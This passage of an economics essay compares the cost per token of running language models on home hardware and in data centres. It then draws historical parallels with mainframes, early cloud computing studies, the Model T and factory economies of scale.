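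At one hour a day, the computer generates 72,000 tokens a day and 105 million over its life, so the hardware costs $38 per million tokens. If it runs all day, it generates 2.5 billion over its life, and the hardware cost falls to $1.58 per million. If the computer draws 200 watts and electricity costs 18 cents a kilowatt-hour, power adds 50 cents per million tokens in either case.

In the table below, each row between the first and the last differs from the first in one way. The row with ten requests assumes that each request slows by 5%, about as much as in the H100 example for dense models, and that power use stays the same.

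| Situation | Hardware | Electricity | Total per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour a day, one request at a time | $38.03 | $0.50 | $38.53 |
| Industrial electricity price (9.64 cents) | $38.03 | $0.27 | $38.30 |
| Hardware at half the price | $19.01 | $0.50 | $19.51 |
| Ten requests at once | $4.00 | $0.05 | $4.06 |
| In use all day | $1.58 | $0.50 | $2.08 |
| All four changes | $0.08 | $0.03 | $0.11 |

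Cheaper electricity cuts the cost per token by less than 1%. Halving the hardware price halves the cost, batching ten requests cuts it by a factor of 9.5, and filling the idle hours cuts it by a factor of 18.5. With all four changes, the home computer would produce tokens for about 11 cents per million, close to the 10 cents estimated for a full GPU rack running a much larger model.

Batching explains more of the gap than the table shows, because a data centre usually runs far more than ten requests at once. In the H100 example, a single request cost 53 times as much per token as a batch of 60. Data centres also have idle hours, so their advantage in the share of time they are busy is smaller than the table shows. For someone who uses a computer eight hours a day, idle time raises the hardware cost only threefold, and batching accounts for nearly all the rest of the gap.

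Energy measurements also separate the chip's effect from that of batching. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models on Apple's M4 Max and NVIDIA's B200 data-centre GPU, running one request at a time. The B200 delivered 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max. Running 64 requests at once on data-centre hardware raised that hardware's efficiency by a further factor of 11 to 20.

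A personal computer that generates text for an hour a day is in heavy use for one person. Someone who asks ten questions a day and gets 1,000-token answers uses the example machine for about eight minutes, and at that level of use the hardware costs $274 per million tokens.

### Are consumer chips cheaper hardware?

Whether consumer chips offer more for the money than a specialised machine depends on the product and on whether the buyer needs memory capacity or bandwidth. Manufacturers sell far more gaming cards and laptops than they would specialised machines, and that volume can lower the price of consumer chips.

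| Hardware | Price | Price per gigabyte of memory | Price per gigabyte a second of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 gaming card, original price | $2,000 | $63 | $1.10 |
| RTX 5090, if 150% dearer | $5,000 | $156 | $2.80 |
| DGX Spark | $4,699 | $37 | $17 |
| M5 Max laptop | $7,000 | $55 | $11 |
| H100 card | $25,000 | $313 | $7.50 |
| H100 with its share of an eight-GPU server | $43,750 | $547 | $13 |

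The gaming card is by far the cheapest source of bandwidth, even at the higher price. The two complete computers provide cheap memory, but their bandwidth costs about as much as an H100's in a server. A person can run a large model on them, but its tokens won't be especially cheap.

Machines sold to individuals also need many users to reach their full calculating speed. By the ratio that Yuan and Long use, an RTX 5090 needs 117 simultaneous requests to do so on a dense model, and a DGX Spark needs 229, compared with 148 for an H100.

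The best-known figures in favour of consumer cards come from Doubleword, which sells batch inference and so benefits if cheap cards can do the work. Dborin's *Chasing Cheap Tokens* compares four RTX 4090 gaming cards with one H100 that rents for almost the same hourly price. With 500 simultaneous requests, the four cards generated 23,600 tokens a second and the H100 generated 13,800. Tokens cost 2.4 cents per million on the gaming cards and 3.9 cents on the H100, a saving of 38%, which is less than the "2x cheaper tokens" in the article's title.

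Doubleword's test model had only 0.6 billion weights, so it fitted easily on every card. Dborin proposes running larger models by dividing their layers among many cards, much as Cerebras does with its wafers, but reports no test of this.

Independent data support the claim for small models. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, measured 6,894 tokens a second on one RTX 5090, using short prompts and an 8-billion-weight model at four bits per weight. Patil's H100 reached 6,238 with a different model of the same size at 16 bits. In another of Knoop and Holtmann's tests, the RTX 5090 ran 1.58 times as fast with four-bit weights as with 16-bit weights. Corrected for this difference, its speed would be about 70% of the H100's, for at most a fifth of the card price. Part of this advantage comes from technical progress, because the RTX 5090 is the newer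 chip.

The gaming card's advantage shrinks when a model needs several cards. Adding a second RTX 5090 raised output by 29% with prompts of 8,000 tokens but lowered it by 5% with 64 short requests at once, because the cards lost time exchanging data. DeepSeek-R1 would need at least 13 of these cards just to hold its weights, even at four bits per weight.

Cheap gaming cards do little to close the gap between a home computer and a data centre, because an operator with many customers can buy or rent the same cards, as Doubleword did, and fill them with batches of requests.

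### The memory shortage

Demand for AI has made memory scarce and raised the price of home hardware. NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) raised the price of the DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699 and attributed the increase to memory supply. According to TechSpot, some consumer cards rose by as much as 150%, and the RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card, went from about $7,600 to $16,000. The increase for the RTX Pro 6000 roughly doubles its hardware cost per token.

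Buyers who want the most memory have fared worst. Apple stopped selling Mac Studios with more than 96 gigabytes during the shortage, then restored larger options with the new model. The 512-gigabyte version now starts at $22,299, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*, and the memory upgrade costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as it did in 2025. Someone who used this machine for an hour a day over four years would pay $15 per hour of use, enough to rent seven H100s at $2 an hour each.

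Growth in AI has made memory more expensive for everyone, at least in the short run. This is the opposite of the external economy that made disk drives cheaper as the computer industry grew. Data centres pay more too, so the shortage does not necessarily widen the cost gap, but it favours anyone who bought a computer before prices rose.

### When local use makes sense

The case for running a model at home is strongest when the person already owns a suitable computer. The purchase price is then spent either way, and an extra token costs only electricity. On the $4,000 machine, electricity costs 50 cents per million tokens, which is less than DeepSeek charges for V4 Flash but more than Doubleword does. If the M5 Max laptop also drew 200 watts, electricity for a million mixed tokens of gpt-oss-120b would cost 3.6 cents, almost the same as CoreWeave's full price.

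A person who uses 72,000 output tokens a day uses 26 million a year, which would cost between $5 and $35 from the two V4 Flash services, plus a charge for input. The $4,000 computer loses $1,000 of its value each year, so buying one only to save on tokens makes little sense at this level of use. But someone who also needs a powerful computer for video editing or games might count little of that $1,000 as a cost of inference.

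Studies that find a huge saving from local use often leave out the hardware. *OpenJarvis* (2026) reports that a local model costs about 800 times less per query than Claude Opus 4.6, but this counts only fees paid to a provider. Knoop and Holtmann's claim that running a model locally is 40 to 200 times cheaper than budget services counts only electricity. They also calculate how long an RTX 5090 takes to pay for itself against GPT-5 nano, a cheap OpenAI model, at January 2026 prices:

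| Tokens per day | Days to recover the $2,000 price |
|---|---|
| 30 million | 292 |
| 1 million | 8,772 |

The second figure is 24 years. If the card cost $5,000, even the heavier user would need about two years. Thirty million tokens a day is an average of 347 a second. One person is unlikely to use that many, but a small company with an automated process plausibly could. Such a company can also batch its requests, so it avoids most of the home user's disadvantage.

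An owner also avoids paying a provider's profit, but competition between providers of the same open model leaves little profit to avoid. The saving can matter more when the alternative is an expensive closed model. Used two hours a day, the $4,000 machine costs about $19.50 per million tokens, less than the $25 that Anthropic charged for output from Claude Opus 4.6. But if a small open model is good enough for the task, the buyer could also get it from a service for much less than $19.50.

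Running a model locally has benefits, such as privacy, that these cost calculations leave out. Apple advertises that its desktops run large models "entirely on device with complete privacy", and Knoop and Holtmann point out that sending sensitive data to another company can create problems under data-protection law. A local model also works without an internet connection, and no provider can withdraw it or raise its price. Someone who values these benefits at more than about $1,000 a year could reasonably buy the $4,000 computer even though its tokens cost more.

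### How good the local models are

Whether a small model is good enough depends on the question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion weights per token on about a million chat and reasoning queries. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, handled 71.3% of them, compared with 48.7% for the best local model of 2024 and 23.2% for the best of 2023.

The paper's headline figure of 88.7% is harder to achieve because it assumes that the user picks the best local model for each query, which requires knowing in advance which one will succeed. On chat alone, the best single model handled 88.9% of queries, but a query counted as handled if another AI model judged the answer at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open model. On one large set of reasoning questions, the best local model answered 64.9% correctly. Many of the rest were hard for cloud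 models too. Choosing the best of three leading cloud models for each question gave only 82.9%.

These queries were all single questions with single answers. The percentages may not apply to long tasks, such as writing and testing software, because a model has more chances to go wrong in them.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also simulated a system that sends easy queries to small models on Apple computers and hard ones to Qwen3-235B in a data centre. With a router that chose correctly 80% of the time, the system cost 59% less than sending every query to Qwen3-235B. The researchers attribute most of the saving to the smaller models, not the local hardware. A data centre could run the same small models in large batches and would probably save more.

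Home users also get new abilities later. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on one gaming graphics card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real delay might be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. In 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag for open models of any size at four months, but the strongest open models are too large for most home computers.

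The best open model that fits on a high-end Apple laptop has nonetheless improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that its score on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability rose from 10 in May 2024 to 33 in October 2025 and 47 in May 2026. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) listed scores of 51 for the open model GLM-5.2 and 60 for Claude Fable 5, although the two sources may use different versions of the index.

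The laptop's score of 47 is for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which fits in the laptop's memory only when most of its weights are compressed to about two bits each. Artificial Analysis probably tested the model at full precision, so the laptop version may perform below that score. A cloud service has enough memory to run the uncompressed model, so it can give better answers at a lower price.

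## Mainframes, personal computers and the first cloud data centres

In the 1950s and 1960s, an organisation that used computers usually had one mainframe, a large computer that everyone shared. Small computers later took over much of the mainframes' work, and in the 2000s cloud companies began to move that work back into large data centres. The economic argument for large data centres was based on different costs from the earlier argument for large mainframes.

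### Grosch's law

Herb Grosch, an astronomer who became a computer specialist, argued in 1953 that a machine must be a hundred times as fast to do each calculation ten times as cheaply. Such a machine costs ten times as much to run, so the rule, known as Grosch's law, makes performance rise with the square of cost:

Performance = constant × cost²

The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes Grosch's example. A multiplication cost about four cents on a desk calculator, while a big computer did a million an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent. Multiplication was therefore 100 times cheaper on the computer, so by Grosch's rule the computer should have been 10,000 times as fast. It was, if a person with a desk calculator did 100 multiplications an hour.

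Kenneth Knight tested the law on 225 computers introduced between 1944 and 1963, and later on 63 more from 1963 to 1967. He estimated each machine's speed from about 30 characteristics, such as the time it took to add two numbers or read data, and measured cost by rent. Two IBM machines from the autumn of 1959 fit the law well. The large 7090 rented for 34 times as much as the small 1620 and did scientific work about 1,000 times as fast, close to the 1,156 times (34 squared) that the law predicts.

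The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) repeated the analysis with modern software. In the table, an exponent of 1 would mean no economy of scale, and an exponent of 2 would match Grosch's law.

| Computers and type of work | Knight's exponent | The Shape of Code's exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–61, commercial | 2.18 | 2.38 |
| 1950–61, scientific | 1.92 | 3.56 |
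| 1963–67, both types | 2.5 and 3.1 | 2.85 and 2.94 |

The Shape of Code concludes that Grosch's law had broken down by 1963, but the higher exponents mean that large machines had an even bigger advantage than Grosch claimed. The two results for early scientific work are far apart, and the article suggests that one of them is wrong. Knight left out machines that performed well below the curve for their year, which may explain part of the difference.

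These exponents are based on rents, so they don't measure what the computers cost to build. Knight suspected that manufacturers might have set their prices with Grosch's law in mind. The advantage also disappeared at the top of the range. IBM's Stretch, the most powerful machine in the first data set, rented for 4.7 times as much as the 7090 but was only 3.8 times as fast.

By the 1980s, buyers could choose between mainframes, mid-sized minicomputers and desktop microcomputers, and the evidence for Grosch's law was much weaker. Ein-Dor found in *Grosch's law re-revisited* (1985) that it still seemed to hold within each size class but not between classes. For example, a bigger mainframe could be a better buy than a smaller one without being a better buy than a microcomputer. Mendelson went further in *Economies of scale in computing* (1987) and found constant returns to scale, meaning that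 twice the money bought only twice the performance. *Computer hardware performance* also found no economies of scale among mainframes and large minicomputers from 1981 to 1985, using either purchase or lease prices.

These results conflict on whether economies of scale persisted within a class of computer. The Shape of Code says that critics found statistical flaws in the later studies and that the public data are too sparse to settle the question. Still, the advantage of larger machines was much harder to find in the later studies than in Knight's data.

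### Why small computers won

Manufacturers in Knight's day made most computers in quantities of tens to thousands. The microprocessor, which put a whole processor on one chip, arrived in 1971, and factories eventually made them by the million. A design that cost $50 million would add $50,000 to the cost of each of 1,000 mainframes, but only $5 to the cost of each of 10 million microprocessors. Factories also became more efficient with experience, as car plants had.

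The important economy of scale was now in making chips, and someone who bought a single computer got most of the benefit. Making chips still requires enormous factories. *Above the Clouds* (Armbrust, Fox and colleagues, 2009) put the cost of a chip production line at more than $3 billion, which only a handful of companies could justify for their own products. Other companies could pay a contract manufacturer to make their chips.

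In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch objected that a $5,000 desktop computer would soon run out of numbers to process, and that it would no longer be a $5,000 machine once the buyer had added disks, memory, printers and software. This was a fair warning against comparing processors instead of complete systems, but the added parts and software became cheaper too. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert Reuben John Grosch* dates the end of Grosch's law to the mid-1980s.

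There were other reasons for the change besides cost. Bresnahan (1996) describes large business systems as hard to use, hard to change and run by unresponsive bureaucracies. A new arrangement, client/server, divided the work between shared servers and the personal computers on people's desks. Makers of large systems then suffered steep falls in sales, profits and market value. Some of the lost sales may only have been delayed, since *The Competitive Crash in Large-Scale Commercial Computing* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1994) reports that many buyers in the early 1990s were waiting for client/server to mature.

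The small machines wasted much of their capacity. *The Economics of the Cloud* (Harms and Yamartino, 2010) reports that companies bought servers for each new need and left them running at 5–10% utilisation. Work done on a server that is 10% busy costs less than work done on a shared machine that is 80% busy only if the server's capacity costs less than an eighth as much. Mass production could make capacity that cheap, but once large operators bought the same processors, they could combine low prices with high utilisation.

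### The first cloud estimates

Three studies from 2009 and 2010 tried to measure the advantage of doing so. The comparison in *Above the Clouds* uses figures for 2006:

| | About 1,000 servers | About 50,000 servers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, per megabit a second, per month | $95 | $13 | 7.3 |
| Storage, per gigabyte, per month | $2.20 | $0.40 | 5.5 |
| Servers per administrator | 140 | More than 1,000 | More than 7 |

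Armbrust and colleagues write that very large centres also buy hardware and electricity at a fifth to a seventh of the usual price, but the table does not include servers or power. They mention other estimates of a three- to fivefold advantage. Harms and Yamartino, who worked at Microsoft, report a much smaller hardware discount of up to 30% for large buyers.

The gap in electricity prices came largely from location. *Above the Clouds* lists 3.6 cents a kilowatt-hour in Idaho, which has hydroelectric power, 10 cents in California and 18 cents in Hawaii. Harms and Yamartino report that large providers could pay as little as 2.2 cents by choosing cheap sites and buying in bulk, compared with an American commercial average of 10.15 cents.

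How much this mattered depends on electricity's share of the total. Greenberg, Hamilton and colleagues, in *The Cost of a Cloud*, divided a large data centre's costs as follows:

| Item | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Servers | 45% |
| Power and cooling equipment | 25% |
| Electricity | 15% |
| Network | 15% |

Harms and Yamartino put electricity at 15–20% of costs and expected it to become the largest cost. That had not happened when Microsoft (2013) described the cost shares as "remarkably stable" and calculated that, over three years, a $2,000 server cost $55 a month and its power $12. In Epoch AI's model of a gigawatt AI campus, electricity is only 7% of costs.

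Harms and Yamartino treat pooling demand as a separate source of savings. They calculate that a pool of 1,000 servers could run at about 90% utilisation if demand varied only at random. But an average organisation's peak demand can be twice its daily average, and peaks in some industries reach ten times the average. Companies with up to 1,000 servers also bought 30–40% more of them than a public cloud would need, because they could not predict their growth.

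With all these effects included, the total cost in their model is 80% lower in a centre with 100,000 servers than in one with 1,000. Purchasing power explains less than half of that. If electricity is 20% of the cost, paying 2.2 cents instead of 10.15 saves 16% of the total. A 30% discount on servers that make up 45% of the cost saves another 14%. The rest has to come from staff, pooled demand and shared software, whose effects the paper does not separate.

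Harms and Yamartino also estimate that an organisation with about 1,000 servers of its own would pay ten times as much as in a public cloud. *Economics of the cloud* (2010), Microsoft's blog post announcing the paper, says only that private clouds "may one day" cost that much more.

Nearly everyone involved had an interest in the result. Microsoft was selling cloud services, and in its post it called the paper's conclusions "a powerful motivator" for that business. Google, Microsoft and Sun were founding sponsors of the Berkeley laboratory that produced *Above the Clouds*, and Amazon's cloud division also supported it. The studies were also not independent of one another. James Hamilton supplied the 2006 comparison in *Above the Clouds* and the figure of 140 servers per administrator in Microsoft's paper, and he co-wrote *The Cost of a Cloud*. He was working for Amazon Web Services by the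 time he publicised that last paper. These connections don't make the figures wrong, and low utilisation in company server rooms was widely reported, but the 80% saving was modelled by a cloud seller and not measured.

### What a language model changes

Staff costs were a large part of the case for big centres because servers were cheap. If an administrator costs $150,000 a year and looks after 140 servers, each server's share is $1,070, more than the $667 a year that Microsoft's $2,000 server cost. A server with eight GPUs at $2 an hour each costs $140,000 a year, so the same $1,070 adds less than 1%. Even if GPU servers needed five times as much attention, staff would add under 4%. A company with a single rack cannot hire a fraction of an administrator, and one full-time salary would add 12% to the rack's cost of $1.3 million a year.

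Sharing a language model saves far more than sharing an ordinary server. Customers who share an ordinary server fill its idle time. If one customer kept it 10% busy, sharing can cut the cost per customer by at most a factor of ten, and if one customer kept it busy all day, sharing saves nothing. A GPU that answers one person's requests all day is also fully busy, but batching still lets it serve many more people. In the H100 example, a batch of 60 cut the cost per token by a factor of 53.

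The closest parallel in the cloud studies is "multi-tenancy", in which many customers use a single running copy of a program. Each copy needs some computing power however few people use it. In one example from Microsoft's IT department, server load rose only 16% from its lowest point of the day to its highest, although the number of users varied much more. Customers who share a copy share this overhead. Users of a language model similarly share the reading of its weights, which is the largest saving in language-model inference. Harms and Yamartino could not isolate the saving from multi-tenancy in their data, so they assumed it was zero.

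The saving from shared weights also runs out at a much smaller size, since one full rack of 72 GPUs is enough to capture most of it. By comparison, NANOG's *Data Center Challenges*, a set of slides that shares an author with *The Cost of a Cloud*, says that power supply and economies of scale led companies to build centres of 50,000 to 200,000 servers.

### What would let small machines win again

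The microprocessor beat the mainframe because mainframes used a different and more expensive technology. A data centre can buy any chip that a household can, so cheaper chips alone would not give small machines a cost advantage. Sharing hardware would also have to become less valuable.

This could happen if each user's own data grew large compared with the model. In a long conversation, the most that batching can save is:

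Largest possible saving = 1 + (size of weights ÷ size of one user's KV cache)

For the 70-gigabyte model, with 160 kilobytes of cache per token, batching can make tokens up to 45 times cheaper when conversations are 10,000 tokens long. At about 440,000 tokens, if the model could handle that many, the cache would be as large as the weights and batching could at most halve the cost. But the user would need a machine with 140 gigabytes of fast memory to hold both. Model designers are also making caches smaller, as DeepSeek did, which increases the saving from batching.

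Faster memory could have the same effect. If memory as fast as the SRAM in Groq's and Cerebras's chips were as cheap as ordinary computer memory, one user could keep a chip's calculating units busy, though the owner would still pay for the hours when the chip was idle. A small model would make this easier because it needs less of the fast memory.

A single user could also supply a whole batch, for example by running 60 AI agents at once on the same model. At 10,000 tokens each, the agents' caches would take up 96 gigabytes, more than the model. The owner would also need enough work to keep the agents running for most of the day.

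## The Model T and other mass-produced goods

Mass production made microprocessors cheap, as it had made cars cheap half a century earlier. The best-known example is Ford's Model T, whose price fell for most of its 19 years in production.

### Fifteen million cars of one design

Ford launched the Model T in 1908 at $850 for the open touring car. It built about 10,000 in the car's first full year of production and about 2 million in 1923. By the mid-1920s the touring car cost $290, although consumer prices had nearly doubled. After inflation, its price had fallen by about four-fifths.

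*Limits of the Learning Curve* (William Abernathy and Kenneth Wayne, 1974) compares the Model T's price with the total number Ford had built. From 1909 to 1923, the inflation-adjusted price fell by about 15% each time the total doubled. The total doubled between nine and ten times in those years, so the price fell by nearly 80% overall.

Large volumes made specialised equipment affordable, because the cost of a machine that could make only one part was spread over many cars. In 1913 and 1914 Ford also introduced the moving assembly line, which cut the labour needed to assemble a chassis from about twelve and a half hours to an hour and a half.

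The assembly line was an invention, so some of the fall in price came from technical progress. A smaller rival could have copied it, but would have gained less because it built fewer cars. Prices are also only a rough guide to Ford's costs, because its profit on each car could change.

Ford's specialisation in the Model T became expensive when buyers' tastes changed. Ford sold more than half of all new American cars in 1921, but buyers increasingly wanted heavier, enclosed cars, and the Model T had a light chassis designed for an open body. Ford stopped making it in May 1927 and closed for most of a year to prepare its successor, the Model A. Ford replaced 15,000 machine tools, rebuilt 25,000 more and laid off 60,000 workers in Detroit. Abernathy and Wayne put the loss at $200 million. They argue that a company that keeps cutting costs by standardising its product gradually loses the ability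 to change it.

The $200 million changeover cost works out to about $13 for each of the 15 million cars. Specialisation had therefore saved far more than that, at least before counting the customers Ford lost to General Motors.

### Learning curves

Abernathy and Wayne were testing a pattern that Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, described in 1936. Wright found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by 20% with each doubling of total production:

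Labour for the latest aircraft = labour for the first × 0.8^(number of doublings)

The 1,024th aircraft comes after ten doublings, so it needs about 11% as much labour as the first. Later studies of other products mostly found declines of 10 to 25% per doubling.

A learning curve depends on a producer's total output to date, whereas an economy of scale depends on its output per year. A small factory that has run for 20 years may have learned more than a large one that opened last year. Lecraw (1978), in *Economies of Scale in Canadian Manufacturing*, distinguishes three causes of falling product costs: the total volume a company expects to make, its rate of production, and how long production lasts. These causes are hard to separate in practice because large producers also gain experience faster. If two companies start together and one makes ten times as much as the other, a 15% learning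 rate would give the larger producer 42% lower unit costs, even if its larger factory had no other advantage.

The gains from learning can stop or reverse. *Profit from the Learning Curve* (Hirschmann, 1964) shows that aircraft production costs could level off or rise near the end of a contract, as workers moved to other production lines. Costs could also rise midway through if a change of model interrupted the work.

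Hirschmann also argues that a process with fewer workers offers less room for learning, and a data centre has very few workers for its cost. Inference gets cheaper largely through better software, which an operator can copy to all its machines at once. AMD's hundredfold improvement to DeepSeek V4, for example, did not depend on first producing a huge number of tokens. Since much of this software is free to everyone, experience probably gives a large operator a less secure lead than it gave Ford.

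### The six-tenths rule

A factory can also be cheaper to build per unit of capacity if it is larger. Chemical engineers estimate the cost of a new plant with the six-tenths rule:

Cost of new plant = cost of existing plant × (new capacity ÷ existing capacity)^0.6

Doubling the capacity multiplies the construction cost by 1.52, so the capital cost per unit of capacity falls by 24%. A plant a tenth the size costs a quarter as much to build, so its capital cost per unit is about 2.5 times as high. Lumen Learning's *Reading* gives a simpler version of the rule, in which the percentage increase in cost is six-tenths of the percentage increase in output. This works for small increases, but for a doubling it gives a 60% rise in cost instead of 52%.

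Much of the saving comes from geometry. Chemical Engineering's *Why Big Always Wins* points out that most tanks, pipes and other vessels start as flat material. The amount of material depends on the vessel's surface area, while its capacity depends on its volume. A tank twice as large in every dimension needs four times as much metal and holds eight times as much, so the metal needed grows with capacity to the power of 0.67. Lumen Learning compares a 4-inch pipe with an 8-inch one, which has twice the circumference and four times the cross-sectional area. If cost is proportional to circumference, the exponent for pipes is 0.5, which means a larger saving than for tanks.

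A real plant also needs pumps, controls and foundations, and its exponent depends on the mix. A worked example in Process Engineering's *Cost/Capacity Relationships from First Principles* gives 0.64, plus or minus 0.02. At that exponent, doubling the plant's capacity cuts capital cost per unit of capacity by 22%.

The rule is less reliable for very small plants. In *The Scaling Economics of Small Unit Operations*, Weber, Askander and Barclay (2021) offer a different formula for equipment below the rule's intended range. They are interested in raw materials that occur in small amounts at scattered sites and cost too much to transport to one big plant. AIChE's *Will It Cost Less to Scale Up or Number Up Your Process?* (2021), which discusses their work, uses the term "numbering up" for adding more copies of a small unit instead of building a larger one. The choice depends on the exponent. *Scaling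 Relations in Modular Process Design* (2019) shows that technologies with much lower unit costs in large plants have much higher unit costs in small ones.

Data centres grow mostly by numbering up, which means adding more units of the same size. The hundredth rack costs about as much as the first, apart from any discount. The building and its cooling and power equipment may follow something like the six-tenths rule, but they make up only 12–18% of the cost of the gigawatt campus in Epoch AI's model. Even if they followed the rule exactly, doubling the site would lower the total cost per gigawatt by only 3 or 4%.

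### How large an efficient factory is

Capital is only part of the cost of making consumer goods, so economists have also asked engineers how total cost changes with a plant's size. F. M. Scherer and colleagues did this in 1975 for twelve industries in seven countries. *Merger Control and Enterprise Competitiveness* (Stennek and Verboven, 2001) reproduces the American results, which assume the best technology of the mid-1960s. Seven of the industries appear below.

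| Product | Efficient plant, output a year | Extra cost per unit in a plant one-third the size | Share of US market an efficient company needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leather shoes | 1 million pairs | 1.5% | 1% |
| Cigarettes | 36 billion | 2.2% | 6–12% |
| Car batteries | 1 million | 4.6% | 2% |
| Beer | 4.5 million barrels | 5.0% | 10–14% |
| Refrigerators | 800,000 | 6.5% | 14–20% |
| Glass bottles | 133,000 tons | 11.0% | 4–6% |
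| Cement | 7 million barrels | 26.0% | 2% |

In six of the twelve industries, a plant one-third the efficient size had costs no more than 5% higher. Most large manufacturers were therefore bigger than they needed to be to keep production costs low. The three leading battery makers each held an average of 18% of the market, nine times the share they needed.

The market shares in the table account for the savings companies make by running several plants. An efficient refrigerator company needed four to eight plants, so one plant supplied roughly 3% of the market. By the earlier estimate, one full rack running Kimi K2.6 would supply less than 0.1% of the world's tokens. By this measure, inference has room for many more efficient producers than refrigerator manufacturing did.

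Other engineering studies broadly agree. Tarr notes in *The Minimum Optimal Scale Steel Plant in the Mid-1970's* that Scherer's estimate of 4 million tons a year for steel matched one by Pratten and Dean. Pratten's 1988 survey of European industries found the largest economies of scale in products such as vehicles, machinery and chemicals, and generally small ones in clothing, food, drink and tobacco.

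The estimates are weak in that they describe hypothetical plants, and Scherer's also leave out selling and distribution costs. Lecraw doubts that an industry has a single efficient size. Where wages are low, for example, a company may do better with more workers and less automation, which makes a smaller plant efficient. A company may also need to be larger for research or marketing than for production.

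### Half-empty racks and small factories

Epoch AI's rack reaches its lowest cost when serving about 870 requests at once. The table compares a rack serving fewer requests with a chemical plant built for less output.

| Fraction of the efficient size | Cost per token on a rack with a smaller batch | Capital cost per unit in a smaller chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.7 times as high | 1.3 times as high |
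| One third | 2.3 times as high | 1.6 times as high |
| One tenth | 7.0 times as high | 2.5 times as high |

The two columns measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable, even though inference looks far more sensitive to scale. The rack figures are for a full-size machine with too little work, and the chemical plant figures are for a smaller plant running at full capacity. The plant figures also cover only capital, whereas the rack figures include nearly all costs.

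With a tenth of the requests, the rack still produces about 14% of its maximum output, because a step takes less time when the batch is smaller. The cost per token therefore rises by less than tenfold. If customers wanted only a tenth of the tokens, however, it would rise almost tenfold.

An underused rack should be compared with an underused factory:

Unit cost compared with full load = share of cost that varies with output + (fixed share ÷ load utilisation)

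Suppose that materials and other variable costs make up 80% of a factory's unit cost at full load, and that a data centre's only variable cost is electricity, which is 7% of the cost in Epoch AI's model.

| Load utilisation | Factory | Data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 9.4 |

The factory's 80% is invented, and the real share varies widely between industries. But any product that uses a lot of material will have a smaller penalty for idle equipment than inference does.

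A small factory should likewise be compared with a small inference machine that has enough work. SemiAnalysis's comparison of eight-GPU B300 servers with a 72-GPU rack comes close to this, though some of the servers may have been working in groups. Each server has a ninth as many GPUs as the rack, and the servers' cost per token was 1.9 times the rack's at the ordinary speed and 3.1 times at the middle speed. By the six-tenths rule, a chemical plant a ninth the size would have 2.4 times the capital cost per unit. If capital were 20% of total cost and nothing else changed, its total unit cost would be only 1.3 times as high.

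So a small inference installation seems to have a larger disadvantage than a small factory, even when both run at full capacity. But that disadvantage, a factor of two or three, is much smaller than the sevenfold penalty for a nearly empty rack. An operator could avoid most of the sevenfold penalty if a smaller machine can run the model it needs.

### Materials, stock and delivery

Every Model T needed its own steel, glass and rubber, so the cost of a car could not fall below the cost of these materials, however many Ford built. A token needs no materials, but it does need machine time for its own calculations and for reading its request's KV cache. Batching cannot reduce this time, so there is also a minimum cost per token. That minimum is low compared with the cost of serving one user alone, so the cost per token can fall much further with scale than the cost of a car could.

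Manufacturers can also keep stock, whereas a chatbot provider cannot write an answer before it receives the question. A refrigerator factory can run at a steady rate all year and sell in summer what it made in winter. Lecraw notes that random swings in demand matter less at higher volumes, so a large manufacturer can hold proportionately less stock. Pooling demand similarly lets a large chatbot provider keep proportionately fewer spare GPUs.

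Inference operators have two partial substitutes for a warehouse. They can hold batch requests in a queue until machines are idle, and they can store work already done on prompts they expect to see again.

Electricity generation is a closer parallel to AI inference than refrigerators are, because power is expensive to store and costs much more to produce at peak times. Stennek and Verboven describe a study by Christensen and Greene of American electricity companies in 1970. Unit cost fell with company size at first, then stayed roughly flat over a wide range, and companies in the lowest-cost range produced about 45% of the output. So the gains from size can run out even where producers cannot rely on stored output.

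Delivery costs limit the size of many factories. According to Lecraw, a plant is the best size when making it slightly larger would save as much in production as it would add in the cost of reaching more distant customers. Because cement is heavy and cheap, small cement plants can survive despite a 26% cost penalty. Scherer and colleagues found that transport costs confined many cement, steel, petroleum and glass-bottle plants to regional markets. A small plant in a thinly populated part of Canada may similarly have high production costs but the lowest possible total cost.

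Transport costs do not always outweigh the gains from larger plants. *Analysis of Factors Affecting Least-Cost Size of Plant* included collection and distribution costs for milk plants and grain elevators, and still found that total cost per unit fell up to the largest plants observed. Costs at those plants were 20 to 30% lower than at average-sized ones.

A 1,000-token answer is a few kilobytes of text, so sending it abroad costs almost nothing. Shipping costs therefore don't protect a small local data centre from distant competitors, as they do a local cement plant. It is protected only where customers need very short delays or the law requires their data to stay in the country.

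### Variety and shared machines

Product variety makes factories less efficient because they lose time switching between products. Lecraw reports that American plants making household appliances, such as refrigerators, each made one product, while Canadian plants made several lines for a smaller market. Companies may accept the extra cost because shops want a full range, or because a failed product does less damage to a company that sells several.

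Inference handles some kinds of variety far more easily than a car factory does. If one person asks for a poem and another for a tax calculation, the machine can process both in the same batch with the same weights. Switching to another AI model takes longer, but Alibaba's system did it in less than a second, while Ford needed most of a year to change car models. An operator with general-purpose GPUs therefore faces little risk from a change in taste like the one that ended the Model T. Specialised chips carry some of this risk, since a new AI model design can make them less useful.

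Offering many models reduces economies of scale, because requests for different models cannot share a batch. A company with ten large models and modest traffic is in much the same position as a Canadian appliance plant with ten short production runs.

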